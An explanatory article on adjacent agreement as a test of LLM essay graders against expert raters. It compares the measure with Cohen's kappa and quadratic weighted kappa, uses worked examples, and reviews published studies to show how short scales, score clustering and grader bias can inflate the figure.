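# Adjacent agreement as a test of language-model graders against expert raters

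## What adjacent agreement is and why graders use it

Adjacent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give scores no more than one step apart on an ordered scale. Testing companies have long used it to check the people who grade exam essays, and developers now use it to check large language models that do the same job.

A language model acting as a grader, or LLM judge, usually receives a piece of work and a rubric, the written criteria for each score. It returns a score, for example from 1 to 6. A higher score means better work, but the difference in quality between a 2 and a 3 may not be the same as between a 5 and a 6. Expert raters, who have training in the subject, score the same work using the same rubric, without seeing the judge's scores. An evaluator then compares the judge's scores with the experts' scores.

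A pair of scores is exact if the two numbers are the same, adjacent if they differ by one, and discrepant if they differ by two or more. Adjacent agreement counts the exact pairs along with the adjacent ones. For $n$ items, with $x_i$ the expert's score on item $i$ and $y_i$ the judge's,

$$A = \frac{\text{number of items with } |x_i - y_i| \le 1}{n}.$$

In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025) replace the 1 in this measure with an adjustable tolerance $k$. Setting $k = 0$ gives exact agreement, and $k = 1$ gives adjacent agreement.

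### Ten essays worked by hand

Suppose two experts and an LLM judge score ten essays from 1 to 6. The numbers are invented, and ten essays are far too few to test a real judge.

| Essay | Expert A | Expert B | Judge | Gap, A and judge | Gap, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
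| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Expert A and the judge match on four essays, differ by one point on five and differ by two points on essay 7. Their exact agreement is 4/10, or 40%, and their adjacent agreement is (4 + 5)/10, or 90%. The two experts match on seven essays, differ by one point on two essays and differ by two points on essay 8, so they have 70% exact agreement and the same 90% adjacent agreement. Expert B and the judge also have 90% adjacent agreement.

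### Two ambiguities in published figures

Some studies exclude exact matches from the "adjacent" figure. Wood, Nam and Li (2026) do this in *CRASE5 for ACT Writing Technical Report*, which covers the scoring engine for the writing section of the ACT, an American college admission test. They define the adjacent rate as the percentage of essays whose two scores are different but within one point. On 5,128 essays marked for development and style, two human readers had 68.4% exact and 31.0% adjacent scores, with 0.6% further apart. The first reader and the engine had 72.0% exact and 27.6% adjacent scores, with 0.4% further apart. The engine's adjacent rate is lower because it had more exact matches, but on its own that rate would make the engine look worse. Including exact matches, the rates are 99.4% for the two readers and 99.6% for the first reader and the engine.

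Readers often cannot tell whether a reported adjacent agreement rate includes exact matches. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, cite a study by Flodén in which ChatGPT 3.5 graded 463 master's-level exam answers, with "exact grade agreement at 30% and adjacent agreement at 45%". The model came within one grade of the teacher on 45% of the answers if that figure includes exact matches, and on 75% if it doesn't. Reporting the exact rate, the rate of scores exactly one point apart, and their sum would remove the ambiguity.

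The word "band" is also ambiguous. It can mean a single point on the scale or several points that a test merges into one level. In the ten-essay example, suppose 1–2 becomes "low", 3–4 "middle" and 5–6 "high". Essay 7, which expert A gave a 1 and the judge gave a 3, now counts as adjacent because the scores fall in "low" and "middle". Agreement "within one band" rises from 90% to 100%, although no score has changed. Even a 1 and a 4 would count as adjacent under this merging.

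A test can also report scores on a different scale from the one its raters use. ACT readers score from 1 to 6, but the test adds two readings to give a score from 2 to 12. The GMAT, a business school admission test, reported essay scores in half-points but let two raters differ by a full point before their disagreement had to be settled (Siegert and Guo, 2009, *Assessing the Reliability of GMAT Analytical Writing Assessment*). Two ratings "within one" of each other could therefore be two steps apart on the scale that applicants saw.

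### Where the one-point rule comes from

The one-point tolerance comes from large essay examinations, where a single reader's mark was hard to reproduce, so programmes began using two readers per essay. In December 1963, about 80,000 candidates wrote a 20-minute essay for the College Board, and 145 readers scored the essays over the following week. The reported score was the sum of two readings, according to ETS's *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (1964).

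Two readings of an essay will sometimes differ, so a testing programme needs a rule for when to accept both scores. The ACT adds the two scores together if they are equal or one point apart. If they differ by more than one point, a third reader scores the essay, and that reading determines the final score. The GMAT used a similar process. Two raters, one of whom could be a machine, scored each essay, and a third rater, always human, scored it if the first two differed by more than one point.

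A one-point gap does little damage in double scoring because the two readers' scores are added together. If one ACT reader gives a 3 and the other a 4, the candidate gets a 7, halfway between the 6 from two 3s and the 8 from two 4s. Any larger gap triggers another reading.

Developers of machine scoring then adopted the same rule to test their systems. E-rater, an early essay-scoring program, predicted scores from features of syntax, argument and vocabulary. In *Automated Scoring Using A Hybrid Feature Identification Technique* (1998), Burstein, Kukich and colleagues counted its prediction as agreeing with a human score if the two differed by no more than one point, citing the existing standard for human raters. Across 15 essay questions, with an average of 638 responses each, two human raters agreed in this sense 90.4% of the time. E-rater agreed with one of them 89.1% of the time and with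 the other 89.0%. Most of the claims now made for LLM judges derive from this comparison of machine-human agreement with human-human agreement.

When adjacent agreement is used as a test statistic, it lacks the safeguards it has as a scoring procedure. A judge that works alone has no second score to average with and no third reader to check it, so if it gives a 3 where an expert would have given a 4, the student gets the 3. Whether this matters depends on how a programme uses its machine. When the ACT's engine came into use in 2022, it supplied one of two ratings, so averaging and a third reading can still work there. *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (Texas Education Agency, 2024) reports that an engine alone scored roughly 72% of some 9.7 million responses to the state's reading and writing tests that spring. Human raters scored the rest, which included a random check sample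 and responses on which the engine had low confidence. The Texas programme evaluated the engine on exact agreement, a weighted kappa and the difference in mean scores, but not on adjacent agreement.

### The argument from borderline cases

People who defend the metric argue that most one-point gaps are not mistakes. Essay quality varies continuously, but a rubric has only a handful of steps, so some essays fall near the line between a 3 and a 4, and two careful readers can score them differently. The ACT engine, for example, computes a decimal such as 3.589 and then applies cut-offs to turn it into a whole score, so a trivial difference near a cut-off becomes a full point. Tian and colleagues, who tested four commercial models on answers from Massachusetts state tests, make the same argument for LLM judges, writing that one-point differences on partial-credit rubrics frequently reflect acceptable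 variance in interpretation.

There is some direct evidence that an expert's own scores can vary by a point. Wang and colleagues had experts score 141 literature reviews by graduate students on nine criteria, each on a 10-point scale. One assessor accidentally scored the same review twice, four days apart and without access to the first scores. Five of the nine scores were identical, and four changed by one point, two up and two down. If one expert's scores can differ by a point on four of nine criteria, it would be odd to call every one-point gap between an expert and a language-model grader an error. This evidence comes from one review and one assessor, though. Another assessor in the same data wrote the same comment, "Decent number of citations", three times and gave a 6, a 7 and an 8, so an expert's own scores can vary by more than one point.

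One weakness of the argument is that a one-point gap alone doesn't show what caused it. With ordinary rounding, an essay gets a 3 and a 4 if two raters place it at 3.49 and 3.51, but also if they place it at 2.51 and 4.49, almost two points apart. A gap can also come from a consistent tendency in the judge. In the invented table, the judge gave higher scores than expert A to essays 1, 7 and 9, which expert A had scored 3 or less, and lower scores to essays 5, 8 and 10, which expert A had scored 4 or more. Every disagreement was therefore in the direction of the middle of the scale. If the gaps came only from scatter near the rounding boundaries, there would be no reason to expect this pattern.

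Tian and colleagues' mathematics results, mostly on a scale from 0 to 4, show that graders with similar adjacent agreement can differ widely in exact agreement. GPT-5 gave the official score on 83.9% of the answers and Claude Sonnet 4 on 53.9%, but their adjacent agreement was 99.3% and 97.0%. Tian and colleagues interpret the concentration of errors at neighbouring scores as a sign of genuine uncertainty in boundary cases, but they also note that Sonnet's low exact agreement may reflect systematic differences from the human raters. The second explanation deserves at least as much weight, because 43% of Sonnet's scores were off by exactly one point, and uncertainty would account for them only if a great many answers were borderline.

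### Cohen's kappa and quadratic weighted kappa

Adjacent agreement counts a one-point miss the same as an exact match, and it counts all larger misses the same regardless of size. It also does not correct for chance agreement, which is how often two raters would agree if their scores were unrelated but kept their usual frequencies. Evaluators therefore tend to report two other statistics with it.

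Cohen's kappa starts from exact agreement and corrects it for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of exact matches and $p_e$ is the share that chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Expert A gave a 3 to three of the ten essays and the judge gave a 3 to five, so if their scores were unrelated, both would give a 3 on 0.30 × 0.50 = 15% of essays. The same calculation gives 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% for a score of 4 and 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% for a score of 5. The judge never used 1, 2 or 6, so those scores add nothing and $p_e$ = 0.28. With $p_o$ = 0.40, kappa is 0.12/0.72, or about 0.17.

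This is a harsh figure for an ordered scale, because kappa counts a one-point miss as no better than a five-point miss. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) repairs that by penalising each disagreement by the square of its size. Tian and colleagues give the standard formula:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}.$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of items that received score $i$ from the expert and $j$ from the judge, $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $N$ is the number of steps on the scale. Setting $w_{ij}$ to 0 for a match and 1 for any mismatch reduces the formula to Cohen's kappa. For expert A and the judge, the five one-point gaps contribute 5 × 1 and the two-point gap contributes 4, so the squared gaps sum to 9 and average 0.9. The chance value comes from pairing each of expert A's ten scores with each of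 the judge's ten. The squared gaps in those 100 pairs sum to 230, an average of 2.3. The divisor $(N-1)^2$ = 25 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so QWK = 1 − 0.9/2.3, or about 0.61.

The same steps for the two experts give a quite different picture:

| Pair | Exact | Adjacent (exact included) | Kappa | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A and judge | 40% | 90% | 0.17 | 0.61 |
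| Expert A and expert B | 70% | 90% | 0.63 | 0.83 |

The two pairs have the same adjacent agreement but differ in every other column. Wood and colleagues cite 0.70 as the industry's minimum QWK between human and computer for operational use, which this judge would not meet. But kappa depends on how often raters use each score, so Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, cautions against comparing kappas from studies with different score distributions.

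### Reliability and validity

All these statistics describe reliability, the degree to which repeated or independent scorings give the same result. They do not measure validity, which is whether a score measures what it is meant to measure and supports the use someone makes of it. For example, two raters who both mark essays by length could agree almost perfectly without their scores showing a school how well its students reason.

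Low reliability damages validity. Stemler says that if two raters cannot score the same work consistently, any analysis built on their ratings will be spurious. He adds that interrater reliability belongs to a particular set of raters at a particular time, so a rubric that produced high agreement in one study may not do so in the next. But high agreement does not show that a score is valid. On the GMAT, for example, each applicant wrote two essays, one arguing a position on an issue and one criticising an argument. Siegert and Guo found that about 17% of the variance in scores came from people doing relatively better on one task than on the other. Even if raters agreed perfectly about a single essay, that part of the uncertainty about a person's writing would remain.

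Similarly, making LLM judges more consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that averaging repeated calls to a model made its score stable but not more accurate. It also found that two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores could differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a procedure for clarifying rubrics raised agreement among LLM judges but did not detectably change their agreement with expert ratings.

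Agreement with experts is better evidence than agreement among models, but it is only part of a case for validity. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, follow the measurement theorists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane in treating validity as an argument from observed performance to a claim and a use. Besides expert agreement, such an argument needs answers to possible objections, for instance that scores shift when someone rewords the prompt, or that the judge works less well for some groups of students.

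Many evaluations treat agreement with experts as grounds for approving a grader. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that an LLM judge came within one point of the mean of 16 experts on 57.5% of observations, on a scale from 1 to 5, and calls this acceptable practical agreement. Evaluators usually decide whether a figure is acceptable by comparing it with the agreement among the experts themselves. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) states that on subjective rubrics, agreement among humans is the practical ceiling for an automated scorer. Wood and colleagues expect the agreement between engine and reader to match or exceed the agreement between two readers, and they conclude from such results, along with similar score distributions, that the engine is fit for operational use. Some newer methods make the comparison stricter,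 including PRMSE, which measures how well a judge predicts the average score of many experts, and the alt-test, which tests whether a model could replace one of the experts.

In its simple form, which is still the most common, the reasoning is that an LLM judge's scores are valid because the judge and an expert give adjacent scores as often as two experts do. The ten essays meet this condition exactly, with 90% adjacent agreement for every pair of raters, even though the judge gave a 3 to an essay that both experts marked 1.

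## How the scale and the spread of scores raise the figure

Two raters whose scores are unrelated will still score some essays within one point of each other. On a short scale, or when both raters favour the middle scores, they will do so for most essays. The 90% in the ten-essay example therefore means little unless we compare it with the rate expected by chance.

### Adjacent agreement by chance

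If two raters' scores are unrelated, the probability that the expert gives $i$ and the judge gives $j$ is the expert's frequency for $i$ multiplied by the judge's frequency for $j$. Adding these products over all pairs of scores at most one apart gives the chance adjacent agreement:

$$A_e = \sum_{|i-j| \le 1} p_i \, q_j.$$

Expert A gave three of the ten essays a 3, and nine of the judge's ten scores were a 3 or a 4. The score of 3 therefore contributes 0.30 × 0.90 = 27% to the adjacent agreement expected by chance, and the other five scores bring the total to 68%. The same calculation for experts A and B gives 57%, because expert B used more of the scale than the judge did. Observed adjacent agreement was 90% for both pairs. Applying kappa's correction, $(A - A_e)/(1 - A_e)$, where $A$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ the agreement expected by chance, gives 0.69 for expert A and the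 judge and 0.77 for the two experts.

Chance adjacent agreement is higher on shorter scales. Two raters using a scale of $K$ points can produce $K^2$ pairs of scores, of which $K$ match and $2(K-1)$ are one point apart. If both raters use every score equally often, chance adjacent agreement is therefore $(3K-2)/K^2$.

| Points on the scale | Exact agreement by chance | Adjacent agreement by chance |
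|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 78% |
| 4 | 25% | 63% |
| 5 | 20% | 52% |
| 6 | 17% | 44% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% |

Stemler warns that counting neighbouring scores as agreement inflates the estimate when a scale has few points, such as 1 to 4, because most possible pairs of scores are then within one point of each other.

Experts rarely use every score equally often, which further raises the rate of adjacent agreement expected by chance. Suppose experts on a 5-point scale give the scores 1 to 5 to 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5% of essays. A rater who assigns scores at random in the same proportions will be within one point of the expert 90% of the time when the expert gives a 3, 75% when the expert gives a 2 or a 4, and 25% when the expert gives a 1 or a 5. Weighting these rates by how often experts give each score yields 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 77.5%, compared with 52% if both raters used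 all five scores equally often.

A judge that ignores the essays and always answers 3 does better still, at 90%, because it misses only the 1s and the 5s. And a judge that ranks the essays well but scores them all one point too high, giving a 5 where there is no room to go higher, reaches 100%. The table compares these with a judge that gives the expert's exact score on 88% of essays and misses by two points on the rest. (Its QWK assumes that the misses leave its score frequencies the same as the experts'.)

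| Judge | Exact | Adjacent | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with the experts' frequencies | 33.5% | 77.5% | 0 |
| Always 3 | 50% | 90% | 0 |
| One point too high | 5% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Right on 88%, two points off on 12% | 88% | 88% | 0.70 |

The judge that always answers 3, without reading the essays, ranks higher on adjacent agreement than the judge that is exactly right on 88% of essays. If the pass mark is 4, the experts pass 25% of candidates, the judge that scores one point too high passes 75%, and the judge that always answers 3 passes none.

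Correcting for chance fixes only one of these failures. The judge that always answers 3 has chance and observed rates of 90%, so its corrected figure is zero. But the generous judge's corrected figure stays at 100% whatever the chance rate is. To detect its generosity, an evaluator needs the signed bias, which is the judge's mean score minus the experts' mean (0.95 points here).

### Three bands and 12,100 essays

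One recent study closely resembles these invented cases. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemma 3 model on 480 essays with human scores, then tested it on 12,100 other essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The testing company's raters scored the TOEFL essays from 1 to 5, but the public data give only three bands: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5). The model chose the same band as the raters on 77.79% of essays, with a QWK of 0.702. It was within one band on 99.98%, all but two essays.

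On a three-band scale, "medium" is within one band of both other bands. A judge that called every essay "medium" would therefore reach 100% adjacent agreement, more than the model did, while matching the raters' exact band on only 54.3% of essays. Even a judge that assigned bands at random, using each band as often as the model did, would reach about 93.6% adjacent agreement.

A grader can miss by more than one band only by calling a low essay high or a high essay low. Chance would produce about 776 such errors and the model made two, so it can clearly tell the weakest essays from the strongest. But adjacent agreement counts one-band errors as agreement, and the model rated 42.3% of the low essays and 27.0% of the high essays as medium. The two larger errors may not reflect the model's grading. Gayed inspected both essays and found that the stored text breaks off mid-sentence, so the raters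 may have seen different text from the model.

The bands are too wide to support Gayed's claim that the 99.98% confirms the model's errors are small. A 1 and a 3.5 fall in neighbouring bands, so a miss of 2.5 points on the original scale would count as adjacent. A harmless difference between a 2 and a 2.5 would also count as a wrong band. The public data leave out the raters' original scores, so nobody can check how many misses of each kind there were.

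An earlier test of the same model design shows how much the tolerance matters. On 360 essays scored in half-points, 90.56% of the model's scores fell within half a point of the human score, and the QWK was 0.828. The model agreed less well with the raters on the TOEFL essays if QWK is the measure, but its "within one step" figure went up by more than nine percentage points, because a step now meant a whole band. (The essays differed too, and the earlier version of the model had learned from fewer examples, so the tolerance does not account for the whole of the change in QWK.)

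Adjacent agreement can also hide a consistent difference between groups of candidates. Among essays that the raters had placed in the high band, the model agreed on 85.6% of those by German speakers and 51.6% of those by Japanese speakers. It put all the others in the medium band, so adjacent agreement is 100% for both groups. Gayed found the same pattern in the model's half-point scores, which within each band averaged 0.21 to 0.33 points higher for speakers of European languages than for speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The model could be biased, or the essays by speakers of European languages could have been better within each band. Gayed cannot separate the two explanations with three-band data.

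### Four models that look alike

The full mathematics results of Tian and colleagues, from the Massachusetts state tests, show the same problem on a longer scale, mostly 0 to 4. The number of answers more than one point off can be calculated from the percentages they report.

| Model | Answers scored | Exact | Adjacent | More than one point off | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 273 | 83.9% | 99.3% | 2 | 0.951 |
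| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 294 | 61.2% | 99.0% | 3 | 0.832 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 310 | 66.1% | 98.1% | 6 | 0.874 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 297 | 53.9% | 97.0% | 9 | 0.808 |

Exact agreement varies by 30 percentage points, but adjacent agreement varies by only 2.3. The average gap between the model's score and the official one was 0.17 points for GPT-5 and 0.51 for Sonnet 4, three times as large. A reader who saw only adjacent agreement would think the two models were almost equally accurate.

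The order of the models in that column also means little. Haiku 4.5 ranks above GPT-5 Mini on adjacent agreement but below it on the other two measures, and the whole ranking depends on counts of 2, 3, 6 and 9 answers. The study had 332 mathematics answers, and each model's results cover a different number of them, so a few difficult answers missing from one model's set could change its place.

The models differed far more in English language arts, where QWK ranged from 0.393 to 0.890 depending on the model and the criterion. Tian and colleagues' tables for that subject do not include adjacent agreement, so it is unclear whether that measure would have distinguished the models.

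### Central compression

Central compression is a rater's habit of scoring near the middle of the scale. It raises adjacent agreement without any improvement in judgement. In the 5-point example, the random judge's adjacent agreement is 77.5%. It rises to 84% if the judge uses only 2, 3 and 4, for 20%, 60% and 20% of essays, and to 90% if the judge gives every essay a 3.

Language models seem to compress scores toward the middle of the scale, although the size of the effect varies. Gayed's model did so mildly. It put 60.1% of essays in the medium band, compared with the raters' 54.3%, and used both the low and the high band less often than they did. Flodén's study found that ChatGPT 3.5 also gave more medium grades and fewer extreme ones than teachers did, and Tian and colleagues describe this pattern as recurring across studies.

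Even a well-built judge may compress its scores. If it cannot tell whether an essay deserves a 3 or a 5, a 4 is the safest guess, and a model fitted to predict human scores with the smallest average error will learn to guess this way. In the example, though, the judge that always answers 3 is within one point of the experts on every essay they marked 2, 3 or 4 and on none they marked 1 or 5. Its scores would not help a teacher find students in serious difficulty or a committee choose the best candidate for a prize.

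### Changing the scale changes the judge

A finer scale lowers the chance rate, but the choice of scale also affects how raters score. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. The items came from six existing test sets, and the tasks ranged from rating the similarity of two sentences to rating the quality of a chatbot's answer.

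The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score, pooled over all items, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. This measure of agreement is high when raters' scores for the same item differ little compared with the differences between items, and it falls if one rater consistently gives higher scores.

The average gap between humans and models was almost the same share of the scale's range in all three results: 11.1% on 0–5, 12.2% on 0–10 and 11.5% on 0–100. In points, those gaps are about 0.6, 1.2 and 11.5. A one-point tolerance covers the average gap on the shortest scale but is far too small on the longest, so it would have made the three results look very different. Adjacent agreement figures from different scales are therefore not comparable.

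Short scales can still work well. The 0–5 scale gave the highest pooled agreement in this experiment, on a statistic that a one-point tolerance cannot inflate. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions put to chatbots, agreement was highest on 0–10 instead. Li and colleagues also rescaled each model's scores to a common range and compared them across the three scales. The average intraclass correlation between a model's own scores was 0.958 on a set of moral choices but 0.740 on MT-Bench, so the models were not just converting one judgement into different units. For tasks like MT-Bench, validating a judge on one scale therefore does not validate it on another.

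The same data show that a small average error can accompany poor judgement. On the 0–5 scale, MT-Bench had the smallest average gap between human and model scores of the six test sets, 8.5% of the range, but also the lowest intraclass correlation, 0.517. Sentence similarity had a larger gap, 10.2%, but a correlation of 0.905. Li and colleagues explain that the average gap can stay small even when a judge misses the differences between items. The figures are rough because each test set supplied only 25 items, but the pattern is what one would expect when scores cluster.

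### Raw agreement and kappa across 21 judges

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared raw agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, for 21 LLM judges. The judges picked the better of two answers instead of giving scores, so there were no adjacent verdicts to count. On MT-Bench, raw agreement with human experts was between 33.8 and 41.3 points higher than kappa (multiplied by 100). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge by kappa, had 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.511.

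Chance agreement cannot account for most of the gap between Norman and colleagues' raw agreement of 85% and their kappa of about 0.48, although they attribute the gap to it. They describe the three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie) as balanced, which makes chance agreement about one third and gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/0.67, or about 0.78. The reported kappa is probably lower because it appears to include items that the human expert called a tie, while the raw figure leaves them out. Lopsided labels raise chance agreement, as the 5-point example shows, although Norman and colleagues state that balanced labels do.

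Their results on RewardBench, where every pair has one right answer, are a better guide to how much correcting for chance lowers the score. Chance agreement there is about one half, so Gemini's 95.6% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.91, close to the reported 0.898. Across the 21 judges, the gap between agreement and kappa on this test averaged about 10 points. The correction therefore matters, but the figure of 33 to 41 points exaggerates its effect.

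RewardBench also exposes a defect in kappa. The standard program for loading it puts the right answer first in every pair, so the human label is always "A". When one rater always gives the same label, observed agreement equals chance agreement, so kappa is zero no matter how good the judge is. Norman and colleagues described this problem and avoided it by shuffling the order of the answers, after which kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

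### Does clustering justify adjacent agreement?

Scores that merely cluster cause a milder version of the same problem. Clustering is also the best reason given for reporting adjacent agreement. Wang and colleagues report it alongside QWK in their study of graduate literature reviews because the experts' and the models' scores both bunched around their averages. They argue that QWK's correction for chance can give misleading values in such data.

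For errors of the same size, QWK is higher when the scores are more spread out. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between the raters' scores to the average squared gap expected by chance. The chance gap equals the variance of the expert's scores, plus the variance of the judge's, plus the square of the difference between their means. Suppose a judge matches the expert on 60% of essays and is one point off on 40%, so that the average squared gap is 0.4, and that the two raters have the same mean and variance. If both use a 5-point scale evenly, each variance is 2 and QWK is 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.90. If the essays are more alike, and both raters give the five scores to 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5% of them, each variance is 0.8 and QWK is 1 − 0.4/1.6 = 0.75.

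But clustering raises adjacent agreement, as the rise in the chance rate from 52% to 77.5% showed. Replacing QWK with adjacent agreement can therefore overstate how well a grader matches the expert raters, where QWK can understate it.

Wang and colleagues' results show how lenient adjacent agreement can be, even on a 10-point scale, which in principle keeps the chance rate low. When Llama 3, a model from Meta, scored each criterion in a separate prompt, it came within one point of expert F on 88% of scores. Every pair of experts agreed less often: B and F reached 79%, B and C 74%, and C and F 65%. On QWK, however, Llama and expert F had only 0.18, lower than the three pairs of experts, which had 0.25, 0.41 and 0.30.

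The spread of the scores explains much of this. Depending on the criterion, Llama's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.4 to 0.6 points and expert F's had 0.7 to 1.0, with averages close to 7. Given those figures, a judge that gave every literature review a 7 on every criterion would have been within one point of expert F at least about 80% of the time, whatever the exact distribution of F's scores, and roughly 90% of the time if they followed a bell curve. Without reading anything, such a judge would probably have matched or beaten Llama's 88%, and would have agreed with F at least about as often as expert B did.

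Llama's scores may still have some value. On five of the nine criteria, including the logic of the structure and the flow of ideas, its QWK with expert F was higher than expert B's. On grammar, however, Llama and expert F had 91% adjacent agreement and a QWK of 0.05, while experts B and F had 86% and 0.24. When scores are clustered, an evaluator has good reason to distrust a low kappa, but a high adjacent agreement doesn't establish that the grader agrees well with the experts. The evaluator can use the experts' scores alone to compute the adjacent agreement of a judge that always gives the most common score. For expert F, that baseline would have made Llama's 88% look much less impressive.

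## Comparing the judge with agreement between experts

A judge that always gives the most common score shows how much agreement an evaluator can get without assessing the items. The other useful reference point is the expert baseline, the agreement between two experts who score the same items. Without it, readers can't tell whether modest agreement is due to a poor judge or a difficult task. The Massachusetts results, for example, compare each model with the official score, but that comparison alone does not show how often two teachers would have agreed on the same answers.

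The baseline matters most where experts disagree a lot. In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) had three lawyers independently score 50 answers to University of Zurich law exam questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Pairs of lawyers differed by 1.95 points on average, and their mean QWK was 0.49. A judge with a QWK of 0.49 against one of these lawyers would fall far short of the industry minimum of 0.70 that Wood and colleagues cite, but it would agree with that lawyer about as well as another lawyer did.

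### Comparing like with like

In a fair comparison, the evaluator measures expert-expert and judge-expert agreement on the same items, with the same scale and statistic, and compares the judge with one expert at a time. With two experts, the evaluator computes the statistic for the two experts, then for the judge and each expert, and averages the two judge-expert figures. With three experts, the evaluator averages the three expert-expert figures and, separately, the three judge-expert figures.

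*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,100 tasks in law and finance, each with a list of criteria that a good response should meet. Two experts and three LLM judges graded the same responses to 101 of the tasks, marking each criterion as met or not met. Cohen's kappa between the two experts was 0.589. Each judge's kappa with the experts, averaged over the two, was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

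Two of the judges therefore agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did, and Haiku did somewhat worse. These results don't show that GPT-4.1 beat the experts, who scored slightly higher (0.813 against 0.802) on macro F1, a second measure that gives equal weight to the "met" and "not met" labels. With only two labels, adjacent agreement would be 100% for everyone, so a lenient tolerance cannot have inflated the agreement figures in this comparison. Akyürek and colleagues also report 93.9% agreement between experts on whether the criteria were valid, but that would be the wrong baseline for a judge that grades responses.

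*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar design to 54 models. The models and three human annotators scored 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right by comparing them with a reference answer. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.801. Of the models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, but only 27 of these also had a kappa close to or above the human level when compared with each annotator separately. Correlation can miss a judge that is always too harsh, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the correlation. The paper describes a judge that scores 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1 and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

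### Equal agreement, different errors

Even a fair comparison cannot show that the judge's scores are as good as an expert's. Suppose each expert gives an essay its true score with probability 0.6, and scores it one point too high or one point too low with probability 0.2 each. Suppose the experts' errors are independent and no essay's true score is at either end of the scale. Two experts are then two points apart only if one is too high and the other too low, which happens on 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 8% of essays, so their adjacent agreement is 92%.

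Suppose a judge adds a point to 40% of the essays and scores the rest correctly. It is two points away from an expert only when it adds a point and the expert takes one off, which happens on 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of essays. The judge and the expert therefore also have 92% adjacent agreement.

| | Two experts | Judge and expert |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 44% | 44% |
| One point apart | 48% | 48% |
| Two points apart | 8% | 8% |
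| First rater higher | 28% | 44% |
| First rater lower | 28% | 12% |

Exact agreement and QWK do not separate the two pairs either. The average squared gap is 0.8 for both. The judge's scores vary less than an expert's but have a higher mean, and these two differences cancel in the QWK formula. Only the signed bias, which takes the direction of the gaps into account, reveals the problem. It is +0.4 points for the judge and zero for an expert.

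The difference matters when the scores are used. Among essays that deserve one point less than the pass mark, an expert would pass 20% and the judge 40%. Among essays that deserve exactly the pass mark, an expert would fail 20% and the judge none. An expert's errors mostly cancel over a class, but the judge raises the class average by 0.4 points. The 40% of essays that the judge scores too high may also share a trait. If they are all the long essays, for instance, the judge is rewarding length, but its rate of agreement with the experts would not change.

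### What averaging the experts does

Many studies compare the judge with the experts' mean score rather than with individual experts. Independent mistakes partly cancel in a mean, so almost any competent rater will agree with it more closely than with one expert.

In the example, each expert's errors contribute 0.4 to the average squared gap of 0.8. The mean of 16 experts has a squared error of 0.4/16 = 0.025. A seventeenth expert, as accurate as the others, would have an average squared gap of 0.425 from that mean, about half the gap between two experts. A judge with a squared error of 0.77, nearly twice an expert's, would have a gap of 0.795, so it would still appear to agree with the experts slightly better than they agree with each other.

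Averaging experts' scores affects adjacent agreement less predictably, because a mean can fall between two scores. In the example, a third expert is within one point of the unrounded mean of two experts on about 89% of essays, compared with 92% for a single expert's score. If the evaluator averaged a very large number of experts and rounded the mean to a whole point, the third expert would be within one point of it on 100% of essays.

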